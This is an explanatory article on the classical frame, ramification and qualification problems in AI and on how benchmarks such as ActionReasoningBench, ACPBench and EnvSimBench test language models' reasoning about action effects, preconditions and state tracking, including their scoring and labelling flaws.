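# Frame, qualification and ramification problems in language model reasoning about actions

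## Actions, states and the three classical problems

The frame, ramification and qualification problems are difficulties in describing what happens when an agent acts on the world. When someone takes a cup from a cupboard, almost everything else in the room stays as it was, and the frame problem is how a description of the action can convey this. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too, and the ramification problem arises from indirect effects like this. The qualification problem arises from obstacles that a description leaves out. For example, the cup may be stuck to the shelf, which instructions for making tea would not mention.

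Researchers in artificial intelligence described all three problems between 1969 and 1987, while trying to write common-sense knowledge as sentences of formal logic. The problems have become relevant again because of large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People now ask these models what a series of actions will lead to, and increasingly let them carry out the actions. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, analysed the mistakes that language models make on questions about actions and found them closely related to the three problems.

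### One move in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a toy world with a table, some blocks and a robot arm that moves one block at a time. In an example with three blocks, A sits on B, while B and C stand on the table. The arm lifts A off B and puts it on C.

A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as "A is on B". Blocksworld needs only three kinds: on(x, y) means block x rests directly on block y, ontable(x) means x stands on the table, and clear(x) means x has nothing on top of it. Three blocks give twelve fluents (six for on and three each for ontable and clear), and a state gives the truth value of every fluent at one moment. Twelve true-or-false facts have 4,096 possible combinations, but only 13 describe arrangements that blocks can actually be in. State constraints, which are rules that hold in every state, exclude the rest. For example, a block is clear exactly when nothing is on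 it, and two blocks can't rest on each other.

Actions have preconditions and effects. A precondition is a fact that must hold for the action to be possible or to have its expected effect. Moving A from B to C requires that A is on B, that A is clear and that C is clear. All three hold, so the move is executable. It makes on(A, C) and clear(B) true, makes on(A, B) and clear(C) false, and leaves the other eight of the twelve fluents unchanged.

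A domain description specifies which actions exist in a domain, what they require and what they change. It can be written in English or in a formal language. Listing every state with its successor would be impractical, as the survey *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with ten light bulbs. Ten bulbs have 1,024 joint states, and a state-by-state description of a single switch would have to list all of them just to convey that one bulb changes.

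### The STRIPS update rule

The economical alternative is to list only the changes. STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, does this with two lists for each action, one of facts to delete and one of facts to add. It represents a state as the set of fluents that are true, so anything missing from the set counts as false. The next state is then a matter of simple bookkeeping:

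new state = (old state − deleted facts) + added facts

For the move of A from B to C, the calculation looks like this:

```
old state:  on(A,B)  ontable(B)  ontable(C)  clear(A)  clear(C)
delete:     on(A,B)  clear(C)
add:        on(A,C)  clear(B)
new state:  on(A,C)  ontable(B)  ontable(C)  clear(A)  clear(B)
```

B stays on the table, without anyone having to write that it does, because the rule carries over every fact that neither list mentions. This default, that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it, is called inertia, and in STRIPS it follows from the set operations. Applying the rule once for each action in a sequence gives the final state, and the task of finding that state is called projection.

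In the lecture notes *Reasoning about Action and the Frame Problem*, Lespérance points out that this simple approach fails when information about the state is incomplete. A plain set of true facts cannot express that C is either on the table or on B without specifying which. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues add that basic STRIPS cannot express actions with uncertain outcomes, simultaneous actions, actions taken to gain information, or laws that connect one fluent to another.

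The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, dates from 1998 and is now the standard formal notation for planning problems. A PDDL domain file gives the parameters, preconditions and effects of each action, and a separate problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. In its basic form PDDL keeps the STRIPS convention that unmentioned facts persist, so the move needs no more than this:

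```
(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?from) (clear ?x)
                     (clear ?to) (not (= ?x ?to)))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?to) (clear ?from)
               (not (on ?x ?from)) (not (clear ?to))))
```

### The frame problem

STRIPS handles inertia in its update procedure rather than through statements about blocks. The frame problem arises when a theorem prover has to derive what holds after an action using only axioms about that action. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) encountered it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* when they tried to prove that a person who looks up someone's number in the phone book and then dials it will get into conversation with them. The proof failed because their premises did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after consulting the phone book.

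The same gap opens in Blocksworld. The situation calculus, the formalism that grew out of that paper, writes do(a, s) for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. An effect axiom for moving a block is then

On(x, y, do(move(x, y), s))

or in words, after x moves onto y, x is on y. It follows that A is on C after the move. It does not follow that B is still on the table, as Lespérance shows with a nearly identical example. A world in which B evaporates whenever the arm moves A is consistent with the axiom.

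Frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged, can close the gap. For example, if x is on the table and the arm moves some other block, x is still on the table afterwards. But even a small domain needs many of these axioms. With 10 actions and 20 fluents, there are 200 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes two fluents, effect axioms cover 20 of the pairs, and the remaining 180 each need a frame axiom. Variables reduce the total somewhat, since one axiom about x covers every block, but it still grows with the number of kinds of action times the number of kinds of fluent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the general figure as almost MN axioms for M actions and N properties. Adding a twenty-first fluent to the example would require up to ten more axioms, nearly all of them obvious.

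In its original, narrow sense, the frame problem is the problem of describing what actions do without stating everything they don't do. *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), a workshop abstract by McCarthy, gives essentially this definition.

Inertia is hard to express in classical logic as a general rule with exceptions, because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. People want to withdraw the conclusion that moving an object didn't change its colour when they learn that it landed in a pot of paint, and nobody can list all such cases in advance. Researchers therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which new information can defeat an earlier conclusion. These logics had problems too, most famously the Yale shooting problem, in which a natural encoding of inertia allows a loaded gun to become unloaded during a wait, even though nobody unloads it.

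Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 stays within classical logic. It drops the action-by-action bookkeeping and writes one axiom for each fluent. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, set out the general form of this successor state axiom. Leaving out the objects that the fluent is about, it reads as follows for a fluent F and any action a that is possible in situation s:

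F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ stands for all the conditions under which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ for all those under which it makes F false. In words, F is true after the action if and only if the action made it true, or F was already true and the action didn't make it false. The second case, which is the part of the formula in brackets, is inertia.

For the fluent "x is on the table", Lespérance defines γ⁺ as the condition that action a moves x to the table, and γ⁻ as the condition that a moves x onto some block. Under the axiom, x is on the table after action a if and only if either a moved it there, or it was already there and a didn't move it onto a block.

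When x is block B and a is "move A onto C", the part before the "or" is false because the action doesn't put B on the table. The part after the "or" is true because B was already on the table and the action doesn't move it onto anything, so B is still on the table. This derivation needs no frame axiom about B, but it does need an axiom stating that moving A and moving B are different actions, which a human reader assumes without noticing. Twenty fluents now require twenty axioms, however many actions there are, although each axiom gets longer as more actions affect its fluent.

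The "if and only if" rests on the strong assumption that whoever writes the axiom has listed every way in which F can change. If anything else can move a block off the table, the axiom yields false conclusions. Bacchus and colleagues also note that the method assumes a domain without state constraints, because a constraint can produce effects that nobody listed. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential problem of working out efficiently which facts persist, since a short theory can still be slow to use. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved", and within logic that seems fair.

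Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for a broader problem. Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor asked how a mind with an enormous stock of beliefs could tell which of them to reconsider after it acts. This is a question about relevance, which a neater way of writing axioms doesn't answer. Some recent work on language models draws on these philosophers as well as the logicians, including *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), which recasts the frame problem as a natural-language prompt. Two studies described as tests of the frame problem can therefore measure rather different abilities, such as picking out what matters in a complicated story or remembering that B is still on the table.

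### The ramification problem

The STRIPS lists for the move contain clear(B) and clear(C) alongside the facts about where A is. Strictly, they don't need to, because the constraint that a block is clear exactly when nothing is on it determines whether B and C are clear once A has moved from B to C. Someone describing the move in ordinary English would mention only that A goes from B to C. Under that description, "B is now clear" and "C is no longer clear" are indirect effects, or ramifications, which are unlisted changes that follow from the direct effects. The ramification problem, traced in the literature to work by Finger in 1987, is how to derive such changes without writing each one into each action.

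Writing indirect effects into each action's definition works well in a small Blocksworld, but it stops working when consequences form chains or depend on circumstances. In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, flipping a switch lights a bulb, which lights the room, which makes it possible to read there. That last effect doesn't belong in the definition of flipping a switch. Lespérance describes two blocks glued together, so that moving one moves the other. Every action that moves anything would then need a clause about which objects are stuck together. Varzinczak (2014), in *On Action Theory Change*, uses a coffee machine. If buying gets the agent a coffee, and coffee is always hot, then the definition of buying shouldn't also need to state that the agent ends up holding a hot drink.

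A reasoner who applies inertia to every fluent that the action's description omits will wrongly conclude that C is still clear after A is moved onto it. The reasoner has to suspend inertia for exactly those fluents that a state constraint forces to change. How to formalize this correctly is a separate subject of study.

Action languages exist partly for this purpose. They are formal languages for writing short rules about effects, inertia and state constraints, which a solver, a program that computes what follows, takes as input. Gelfond and Lifschitz published the first, 𝒜, in 1993, and later ones such as ℬ and 𝒞 can express indirect effects. Ishay and Lee's *LLM+AL* (2025) pairs an action language with a language model, which translates the problem from English into the action language so that the solver can do the reasoning.

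Whether an effect counts as direct or indirect depends on how the action is described, not on the world. The PDDL action above lists "C is not clear" as an effect, so a model that gets this fact right has followed the description. Given only the sentence "the arm moves A from B onto C", the model would have to infer that C is not clear. Scores for "indirect effects" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which effects the description stated.

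### The qualification problem

The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to work. The usual reference is McCarthy (1977), *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the domain description, the arm can move A onto C if A is on B and both A and C are clear. But the move could still fail because somebody has glued A to B, the motor has burnt out, or an earthquake is shaking the table. One can add preconditions that rule out glue and a burnt-out motor, but there is always another condition.

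The difficulty already appeared in the telephone example. McCarthy and Hayes noted that the page with the number might be torn out, the caller might be blind, someone might have inked out the entry, or the phone system might be down, and that the list could be extended indefinitely. They very tentatively suggested a logical operator meaning "normally", so that dialling would normally lead to a conversation unless there was a statement to the contrary.

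People reason roughly this way. In Lespérance's example, someone who wants to start a car thinks about petrol and the battery. They assume that nobody has stolen the engine or put a potato in the tailpipe, and they change their mind if they learn otherwise. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, argue that this willingness to withdraw a conclusion is the core of the qualification problem, and that solutions to the frame problem in classical logic avoid it only by assuming that actions always succeed. They also distinguish whether an action can be executed from whether it has its expected effect. A gun can fire without killing the victim, who is wearing a bulletproof jacket. In Blocksworld, the arm might release A on top of C, only for A to slide off.

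Authors use the word "qualification" loosely, which matters for tests of language models. Suppose the description requires C to be clear, a fourth block D is sitting on C, and a model answers that the arm can put A there. The model has overlooked a stated precondition. Now suppose the description doesn't mention glue, the story mentions in passing that someone glued A to B an hour ago, and the model moves A anyway. In this case the model had to supply the precondition from general knowledge, and only this kind of error is an instance of McCarthy's qualification problem.

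Some cases fall in between. Vo and Foo explain that Lin and Reiter gave the name "qualification problem" in 1994 to the task of deriving implicit preconditions from state constraints. For example, if no tower may be more than two blocks high, A can't go onto C while C is on B, even though the action's listed preconditions don't rule this out. The description determines the answer, but the reader has to combine two parts of it to work that out.

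Wu and Liu give the qualification problem its classical definition, the difficulty of listing every precondition of an action, and count it among the obstacles found in their error analysis. But the domain descriptions in their prompts state each action's preconditions, and the executability tasks they use ask whether those preconditions hold. Errors on these tasks are real and probably serious, but they are errors in checking stated preconditions. They don't show how a model would handle an obstacle the prompt doesn't mention, such as glue.

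### When the reasoner is a language model

When logicians posed the frame and ramification problems, they were mainly concerned with the labour of writing axioms and the computation needed to reason with them. Somebody who writes all 180 frame axioms still gets the right conclusions. A language model has no such axioms to count. It receives a description and a question, and it produces text. Perhaps something inside the model amounts to a compact representation of inertia, but we can't tell from its answers alone. We can tell from them whether the model leaves unaffected facts alone, draws the consequences that follow, and notices what would stop an action from working.

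This is why a problem can be more or less solved in logic and still be open for language models. A successor state axiom guarantees that B stays on the table, but nothing comparable guarantees it in a model's output. Wu and Liu's ProRAC method, for example, gives a model the current state and one action at a time, and instructs it to write out the state of every object afterwards. STRIPS leaves an unaffected fact as it is, but a model used this way has to write the fact out again after every action and could get it wrong each time.

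In the three-block example, a model makes a spurious change if it predicts that B has left the table, because the action didn't affect that fact. Predicting that C is still clear is a missed update, because the action did change whether C is clear. These errors need separate counts because a model can easily avoid either one, since a model that never changes any fact, for example, makes no spurious changes.

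The same goes for preconditions. A model should go ahead by default and stop when the story gives it a reason to. A model that refused every move because there might be glue would be useless, even though it would never miss a hidden obstacle.

The problems also differ in how answers can be marked. If a formal description fixes the initial state and the effects of every action, a solver can compute which facts persist, what follows from the state constraints and whether the stated preconditions hold, so a researcher can mark thousands of answers automatically. A solver can't compute unstated preconditions from the description, so a person has to decide which ones a sensible reader of the story should have noticed.

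## How tests of action reasoning are built and scored

Most tests of action reasoning start from a domain that planning researchers have already written in PDDL. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage of turning such domains into questions. Its benchmark also covers more kinds of question about actions than TRAC and PlanBench, the two older benchmarks the paper compares it with.

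### From a planning domain to a question

Handa and colleagues took eight domains from the 1998 to 2014 International Planning Competitions, which are contests between planning programs. The domains include Blocksworld, Depots (hoists load crates onto trucks), Grippers (a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms) and Visitall (a robot travels around a grid). The researchers translated each domain description into English by hand and built the questions in four stages.

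1. They generated pairs of an initial state and a goal. A planner, which is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from one to the other, found a sequence for each pair, and a second program checked it.
2. Python templates translated the domains, initial states and sequences into answer set programming, a rule-based logic language that solvers take as input.
3. The solver worked out the state after every action, along with the actions that were possible in that state and those that weren't.
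4. More templates turned these states into questions, with up to three English wordings for each object, action and fluent. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, then paraphrased the result. Three annotators rated the naturalness of a sample at 4.2 out of 5 before paraphrasing and 4.5 after it.

The example item in the paper is a Blocksworld question with seven blocks. This version of the domain has four actions instead of a single move: the hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. In shorthand the item looks like this, although the model reads all of it as English sentences, after a description of the domain:

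```
initial state:  on(b3,b7)  on(b7,b6)  ontable(b6)
                on(b5,b4)  on(b4,b1)  ontable(b1)
                ontable(b2)  clear(b2)  clear(b3)  clear(b5)
                handempty
action:         unstack b3 from b7
question:       which properties of b7 hold now, negated ones included?
```

After the action the hand is holding b3, so b7 is clear, and b7 is still on b6. The question also covers what is false of b7. It isn't on the table or in the hand, it isn't on any of the blocks b1 to b5, and none of the other six blocks is on top of it. That makes 13 false facts and two true ones. (The item comes from the benchmark's ramification version, which adds a few more properties, such as "stable".)

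The English wording can itself be a problem. One phrase for "clear" is "not stacked with any other block", so the item describes b3 as not stacked with any other block and, in the next clause, as on top of b7. These clauses are consistent only if "stacked with" means "underneath", which a model has to infer.

### Kinds of question

The item above is a fluent tracking question, which is about one object after the actions. State tracking questions require the properties of every object. "Effects of actions" questions are about what holds after one further action. Action executability questions cover two rather different tasks, finding the first action in a sequence that can't be carried out and listing every action that is possible in the final state. Numerical questions require a count, such as the number of executable actions. Composite questions combine up to three of the other types. For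 example, a model may have to list the properties of a satellite just before the first impossible action. The test set has 3,498 questions (2,195 true/false and 1,303 free-answer) about sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions.

Earlier tests were narrower. In 2020, Banerjee and colleagues tested much smaller language models, such as RoBERTa, mainly on questions with true/false or one-word answers. TRAC, published by He and colleagues in 2023, asks true/false questions about short action sequences in Blocksworld. PlanBench, by Valmeekam and colleagues, has sequences of up to 48 actions and allows free-form answers, but most of its tasks concern planning. Handa and colleagues count only two of its tasks, state tracking and executability, as overlapping with their own question types.

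*ACPBench*, by Kokel, Katz and colleagues, splits planning into the separate judgements that a planner makes. It sets seven tasks over 13 domains, with yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The two most relevant tasks here are applicability, which is whether an action is possible in a given state, and progression, which is what changes when an action is carried out. The others include checking a plan and working out whether a fact could ever become true.

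| Benchmark | Domains | Kinds of question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC | 1 | 4 | true/false |
| PlanBench | 2 | 8 | free |
| ActionReasoningBench | 8 | 6 | true/false and free |
| ACPBench | 13 | 7 | yes/no and multiple choice |
| ACPBench Hard | 13 | 8 | free |

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) removes the answer options because a planner doesn't get a shortlist. For applicability, a model must list every possible action. For progression, it must give two lists, one of the facts that become true and one of the facts that become false. In one example, the action is loading package p3 into truck t1. The first list should contain the fact that p3 is in t1, and the second should contain the fact that p3 is at its old location.

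That answer is much shorter than the 15 facts about b7, but it tests inertia less directly because a model that lists only changes never has to write out the unaffected facts. The model can still list a spurious change, but with only one step it can't drop a fact partway through a sequence. Kokel and colleagues consider single steps an advantage, arguing that questions about whole sequences, like those in ActionReasoningBench, make it hard to tell where an error came from. Both designs seem useful, but a model that scores well on single steps may still score poorly on sequences of nineteen.

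### What GPT-4o scored in 2024

Handa and colleagues ran their main test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They used OpenAI's o1-preview only for the ramification questions because it cost six times as much as GPT-4o. o1-preview was an early reasoning-trained model, one trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The table shows the percentages of free answers GPT-4o got right when prompted to reason step by step without worked examples.

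| Question type | 1 action | 10 actions | 19 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent tracking | 88.5 | 82.0 | 67.4 |
| State tracking | 73.3 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| Action executability | 27.1 | 34.1 | 41.7 |
| Effects of actions | 82.5 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| Numerical | 11.1 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Composite | 64.5 | 59.1 | 60.3 |
| All free answers | 60.3 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

These results are dated, since GPT-4o is several generations old, and the samples were small. The percentages and standard errors for executability correspond to 48 questions each at the shortest and longest lengths, so the rise from 27% to 42% is seven more correct answers and could easily be due to chance. The overall fall from 60% to 57% is also within the margin of error. The Llama models fell further, from 46% to 39% for the bigger model and from 22% to 12% for the smaller one.

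On true/false questions about executability, GPT-4o's scores fell from 93% for single actions to 71% and then 67% for longer sequences. Its free-answer scores were low throughout and, if anything, slightly higher for long sequences, which suggests that it is bad at judging executability at every length and that the true/false scores alone are misleading.

Static properties are facts that no action in the domain can change, such as whether two locations are connected. Handa and colleagues report that every model they examined was less accurate on these properties in longer action sequences, and they suggest that models overlook facts that no action mentions. On true/false questions, the larger Llama model's accuracy went from 80% to 70% to 68% as sequences lengthened, while GPT-4o's went from 85% to 79% to 83%. With standard errors of around seven points, GPT-4o's figures show no clear trend,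 and Llama's decline is suggestive at best.

The second is a loss of 12 points on false fluents, such as "b7 is not on the table". The paper's introduction defines this figure as the gap between questions that mix true and false facts and questions that contain only one kind, but its results section defines it as the gap between true and false facts. The published scores fit the second definition, because that gap averages about 12 points over the three models and three lengths. GPT-4o's gap was 5 points after one action, 16 after ten and 8 after nineteen.

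Part of this gap may come from how the initial state is described rather than from reasoning about actions. The initial conditions in the example item list only what is true, so even before the hand moves, a reader has to infer that b7 isn't on the table. In STRIPS, anything missing from the state counts as false, but in ordinary English, something left unmentioned may still be true.

### Answer formats and marking

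Models other than GPT-4o also show a gap between true/false and free answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared formats on the ACPBench tasks using open-weight models. On applicability, average accuracy was about 16% with free answers and 82% with yes/no questions. On progression, it was 46% and 85%.

Guessing explains some of this, because random guesses get about half of yes/no questions right. But if we assume that a model scoring 82% guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer, it still answers about 63% of the questions correctly without guessing, far above 16%.

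Most of the remaining gap probably comes from having to make a complete list. Huang and colleagues fitted a statistical model from educational testing, which infers underlying abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities fitted the data best, and strength in one couldn't make up for weakness in the other. They interpret one as checking actions and updating states, and the other as searching through possibilities. Free-answer applicability questions were harder than average on both. A language model can therefore fail such a question because it misjudges a precondition, or because it never considers one of the applicable actions, even if it judges the others correctly.

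Scoring makes this worse. In ACPBench Hard, applicability and progression answers score 1 if the list is exactly right and 0 otherwise. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each of the 15 facts about b7 right, independently of the others, it will get the whole list right only 74% of the time. At 95% per fact, this drops to 46%. Real errors tend to cluster, so per-fact accuracy predicts the list score less exactly than this, but a model can still score low on long lists while getting nearly every fact right. An all-or-nothing score also doesn't distinguish spurious changes from missed updates.

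Strict marking may still be appropriate for an agent that acts on the result, because one wrong belief about which hoist is free can ruin a plan. But an error count for each fact would be a better measure of whether a model understands inertia.

It can also be hard to tell whether a free answer in English is correct. Handa and colleagues marked answers to their ramification questions by hand and used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted with seven worked examples, to mark the rest. The same model had paraphrased the questions and was one of the models under test. In one of the paper's examples, it correctly rejected an answer but did not detect that the answer also left out the robot's location.

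An automatic measure of similarity in meaning did far worse. It gave 0.71 to the correct answer "rgripper1 is free", where the reference answer used the word "available", and 0.89 to a list of grid connections that was full of mistakes. On numerical questions with one action, GPT-4o averaged 87 out of 100 on this measure but got only 11% of the answers right, presumably because the measure rates different numbers as similar.

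Kokel and colleagues consider grading by a language model insufficiently robust, so they wrote a separate checking program for each task. For applicability and progression, the program compares the answer with a stored set. Other tasks need more than a comparison. For example, if a model claims that a fact can never become true, and the fact isn't on the stored list of such facts, the program runs a planner to search for a way to make it true. If the planner finds one, the answer is wrong. This method avoids the errors of a language model judge but requires answers in a fixed notation.

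### Familiar domains and wrong labels

The competition domains have been public for years, and models have probably seen their PDDL files during training. A model could then answer from memory instead of using the description in the prompt. Handa and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did this because it often left out the properties they had added for the ramification questions, even though the description stated them explicitly. This is plausible, but they didn't test it against other explanations, such as those properties being harder for the model. Twelve of the 13 domains in *ACPBench* are also well established, and the other is new.

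Training on the same domains helps. Handa and colleagues gave the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, further training on about 42,000 of their own questions, from the same eight domains and templates. Its average accuracy rose by almost 34 points, to about 4 points above GPT-4o's. The model learned something about these domains, but the experiment doesn't show that it would do better in a new one.

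Some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. Wu and Liu found executability questions labelled "true" although one of the actions was impossible, others labelled "false" although every action was possible, and similar mistakes in the three tracking and effects categories. They suspect a systematic fault. They corrected the errors they found but didn't have time to check every question, and they give no error rate.

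In one Depots question, a sequence of 19 actions is wrongly labelled as executable. In the second action, a hoist drops a crate that it isn't holding. A model that noticed this and answered "false" would have been marked wrong.

The 19 actions in this question are in alphabetical order. The sentences beginning "at depot0" and "at depot1" come first, and those beginning "truck0" and "truck1" come last. All 19 can be carried out if they are reordered so that each truck arrives before a hoist loads it and each crate leaves the stack before it travels. It looks as though the solver computed the correct label for the original plan and a later step sorted the sentences. Wu and Liu don't propose this explanation, and a single item can't show how common the fault is.

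If this sorting error is common, it affects the results for sequence length. Sorting leaves a single action unchanged but nearly always scrambles a sequence of ten or nineteen. GPT-4o's fall from 93% to 67% on true/false executability questions could have happened because the model got worse over long sequences or because more of the long questions had wrong labels. The original scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

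### Scores of newer models

Wu and Liu also tested GPT-4o and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 on TRAC and on six ACPBench domains. The table shows their results for plain prompting, without their ProRAC method, beside the published scores on ACPBench Hard. Their ACPBench figures are averages over the six domains, each of which apparently had only ten questions per task.

| Test | Model | Executability or applicability | Projection or progression |
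|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC | GPT-4o | 97% | 95% |
| TRAC | DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 98% |
| ACPBench, yes/no | GPT-4o | 97% | 93% |
| ACPBench, yes/no | DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 97% |
| ACPBench, multiple choice | GPT-4o | 82% | 93% |
| ACPBench, multiple choice | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| ACPBench Hard | o1-preview | 66% or lower | 89% |
| ACPBench Hard | Qwen3.5-27B | 39% | 76% |

Models from 2024 already scored close to the maximum on TRAC and on ACPBench's yes/no questions for these two tasks, so neither test can show much about newer models. The multiple-choice applicability questions leave a little more room for improvement, mostly because of one domain, Rovers, where GPT-4o scored 40%.

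On the partly corrected ActionReasoningBench, GPT-4o's accuracy with plain prompting ranged from 69% to 98% on executability across seven domains, and from 67% to 83% on state tracking. These ranges leave considerable room for improvement, although an unknown number of labels are still wrong and no model can be expected to match those.

ACPBench Hard still distinguishes between models, at least on applicability. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, scored 39% on applicability with its reasoning mode on. With a memory scaffold, which let it draw on notes from earlier attempts, it scored 47%, and its progression score rose from 76% to 82%. Larger models may well do better, since size and reasoning both helped with this kind of task across the models they tested.

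It is unclear how much better stronger models would do. Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters. They left out proprietary systems such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 because of cost and because others couldn't reproduce the results. The 39% result comes from a mid-sized model and doesn't show the limit of what language models could do in 2026.

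## Whether models leave unaffected facts alone

Suppose a robot carries a parcel from the hall to the kitchen, and ten true-or-false facts describe the house. The action makes "the robot is in the hall" and "the parcel is in the hall" false. It doesn't affect the other eight, such as "the lamp is on" and "the window is shut". Here are three predictions of what is true afterwards.

| Prediction | Missed updates (out of 2) | Spurious changes (out of 8) | Accuracy |
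|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays as it was | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| Robot and parcel leave the hall, lamp goes off, window opens | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| Robot leaves the hall, parcel stays, lamp goes off | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The accuracy is the same each time, but the mistakes have different consequences. Someone who believed nothing had changed would look for the parcel in the hall, while someone who believed the window had opened would find the parcel but also try to shut a window that was already shut.

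Accuracy combines two error rates. Let p be the share of facts that the action changes, m the share of those facts that the model gets wrong, and s the share of the unaffected facts that it alters. Then

accuracy = 1 − p·m − (1 − p)·s

In the example p is 0.2, so missing both updates (m = 1) lowers accuracy as much as altering a quarter of the other facts (s = 0.25). Most actions change much less than a fifth of what is true, and when p is small, missed updates hardly affect overall accuracy. If an action changes 2 facts out of 100, a model that makes no updates is still 98% accurate.

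Many facts have more than two possible values, so a model can update a fact to the wrong value. For example, after a parcel is moved, a model might place it in a room that is neither its old location nor its new one. Studies usually count this as an error on a changed fact, so their figures for changed facts combine missed updates with wrong new values.

Wu and Liu found both missed updates and spurious changes in the answers they analysed. Which error is more common depends considerably on the required answer format.

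### Rewriting the whole state or listing the changes

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, compared two answer formats using 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. In their dishwashing game, the state contains ten objects, and the agent puts a plate it is holding into a mug. For a whole-state answer, the model writes out all ten objects again. For a change list, it gives only the objects that are now different:

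```
whole state:   agent, plate, mug, knife, dishwasher, cup, dish soap,
               glass, bowl, banana   (with every property of each)

change list:   agent   contains: mug, knife
               mug     contains: plate
```

As in STRIPS, whatever a change list leaves out persists, so the model gets inertia free. An omission can cause a missed update but never a spurious change. (In this study inertia wasn't entirely free, since the model had to repeat all the properties of any object it listed.)

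With whole-state answers the model does the copying, and a slip on any unaffected fact is a spurious change.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 2,954 transitions from these games. Some transitions left the state unchanged, for example when the action was only to look around. The table gives the percentage of states GPT-4 got completely right when predicting the direct effects of an action. The prompt included game rules written by a person, rules written by GPT-4, or no rules.

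| Rules in the prompt | Should anything change? | Whole state | Change list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | No | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Written by a person | Yes | 77.1 | 68.4 |
| Written by GPT-4 | No | 73.0 | 89.5 |
| Written by GPT-4 | Yes | 76.1 | 75.2 |
| None | No | 65.3 | 84.6 |
| None | Yes | 70.8 | 67.7 |

Change lists raised the score by 13 to 19 points when nothing should change, but lowered it by 1 to 9 points when something should. GPT-3.5, an older model, showed the same pattern with the human-written rules. Its score rose from 42% to 65% when nothing should change and fell from 43% to 36% when something should.

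Wang and colleagues conclude that transitions without a change are easier in most conditions, but for direct effects this is true only of the change lists. When GPT-4 wrote out whole states, it did no better on actions without effects than on actions with effects, and slightly worse in two of the three conditions. Apart from any malformed answers, which were rare, all of these failures on actions without effects were spurious changes.

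Some of these spurious changes came from misjudging the action, not from bad copying. With change lists and human-written rules, GPT-4 still failed on about 10% of actions that have no effect, presumably because it thought they had one. The failure rate for whole states was about 23%, so copying may account for the other 13 points. The paper suggests a different explanation for the trade-off, which is that change lists leave less room for format errors but are a more complicated format. Both explanations could be partly right.

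When GPT-4 wrote whole states, it correctly updated most simple true-or-false properties that changed. Its errors were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic, such as temperature, or background knowledge, such as the aperture of a camera. GPT-4 could update some properties correctly when asked only about changes the environment made by itself, but it more often left them unaltered when it also had to predict the effects of the action. Whole-state answers therefore contain missed updates as well as spurious changes.

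### Tool calls in EnvSimBench

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models than GPT-4, which is long out of date, and used only change lists. Its environments are small software systems, such as one that manages mutual funds and one that handles logins on a phone. Each item involves a tool call, a request to run one function of the software.

To build the test, the researchers let an agent make calls in these systems while an ordinary program executed them and recorded the state before and after each call. They selected 400 calls from 167 environments. For each one, a model receives the complete state before the call, the call and the tool's source code. It has to predict the message the tool returns and list the changes to the state, each an addition, modification or deletion at a named place. A program applies the list to the old state and compares the result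 with the recorded state, and the item is counted as wrong if any value is wrong.

Nothing should change in 100 of the 400 calls. Of these, 20 fail and 80 succeed without altering anything (presumably most of the 80 are look-ups). The other 300 calls each make between 1 and 12 changes. The seven models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they ran with reasoning mode off in the main test.

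The models got the state right in 97.5% to 100% of cases in every subgroup when nothing should change, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in only 10% of cases and the other six in 17% to 23% when something should. Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 items for each number of changes. The table shows the range of scores across the seven models.

| Changes the call makes | Original 400 items | Larger set |
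|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

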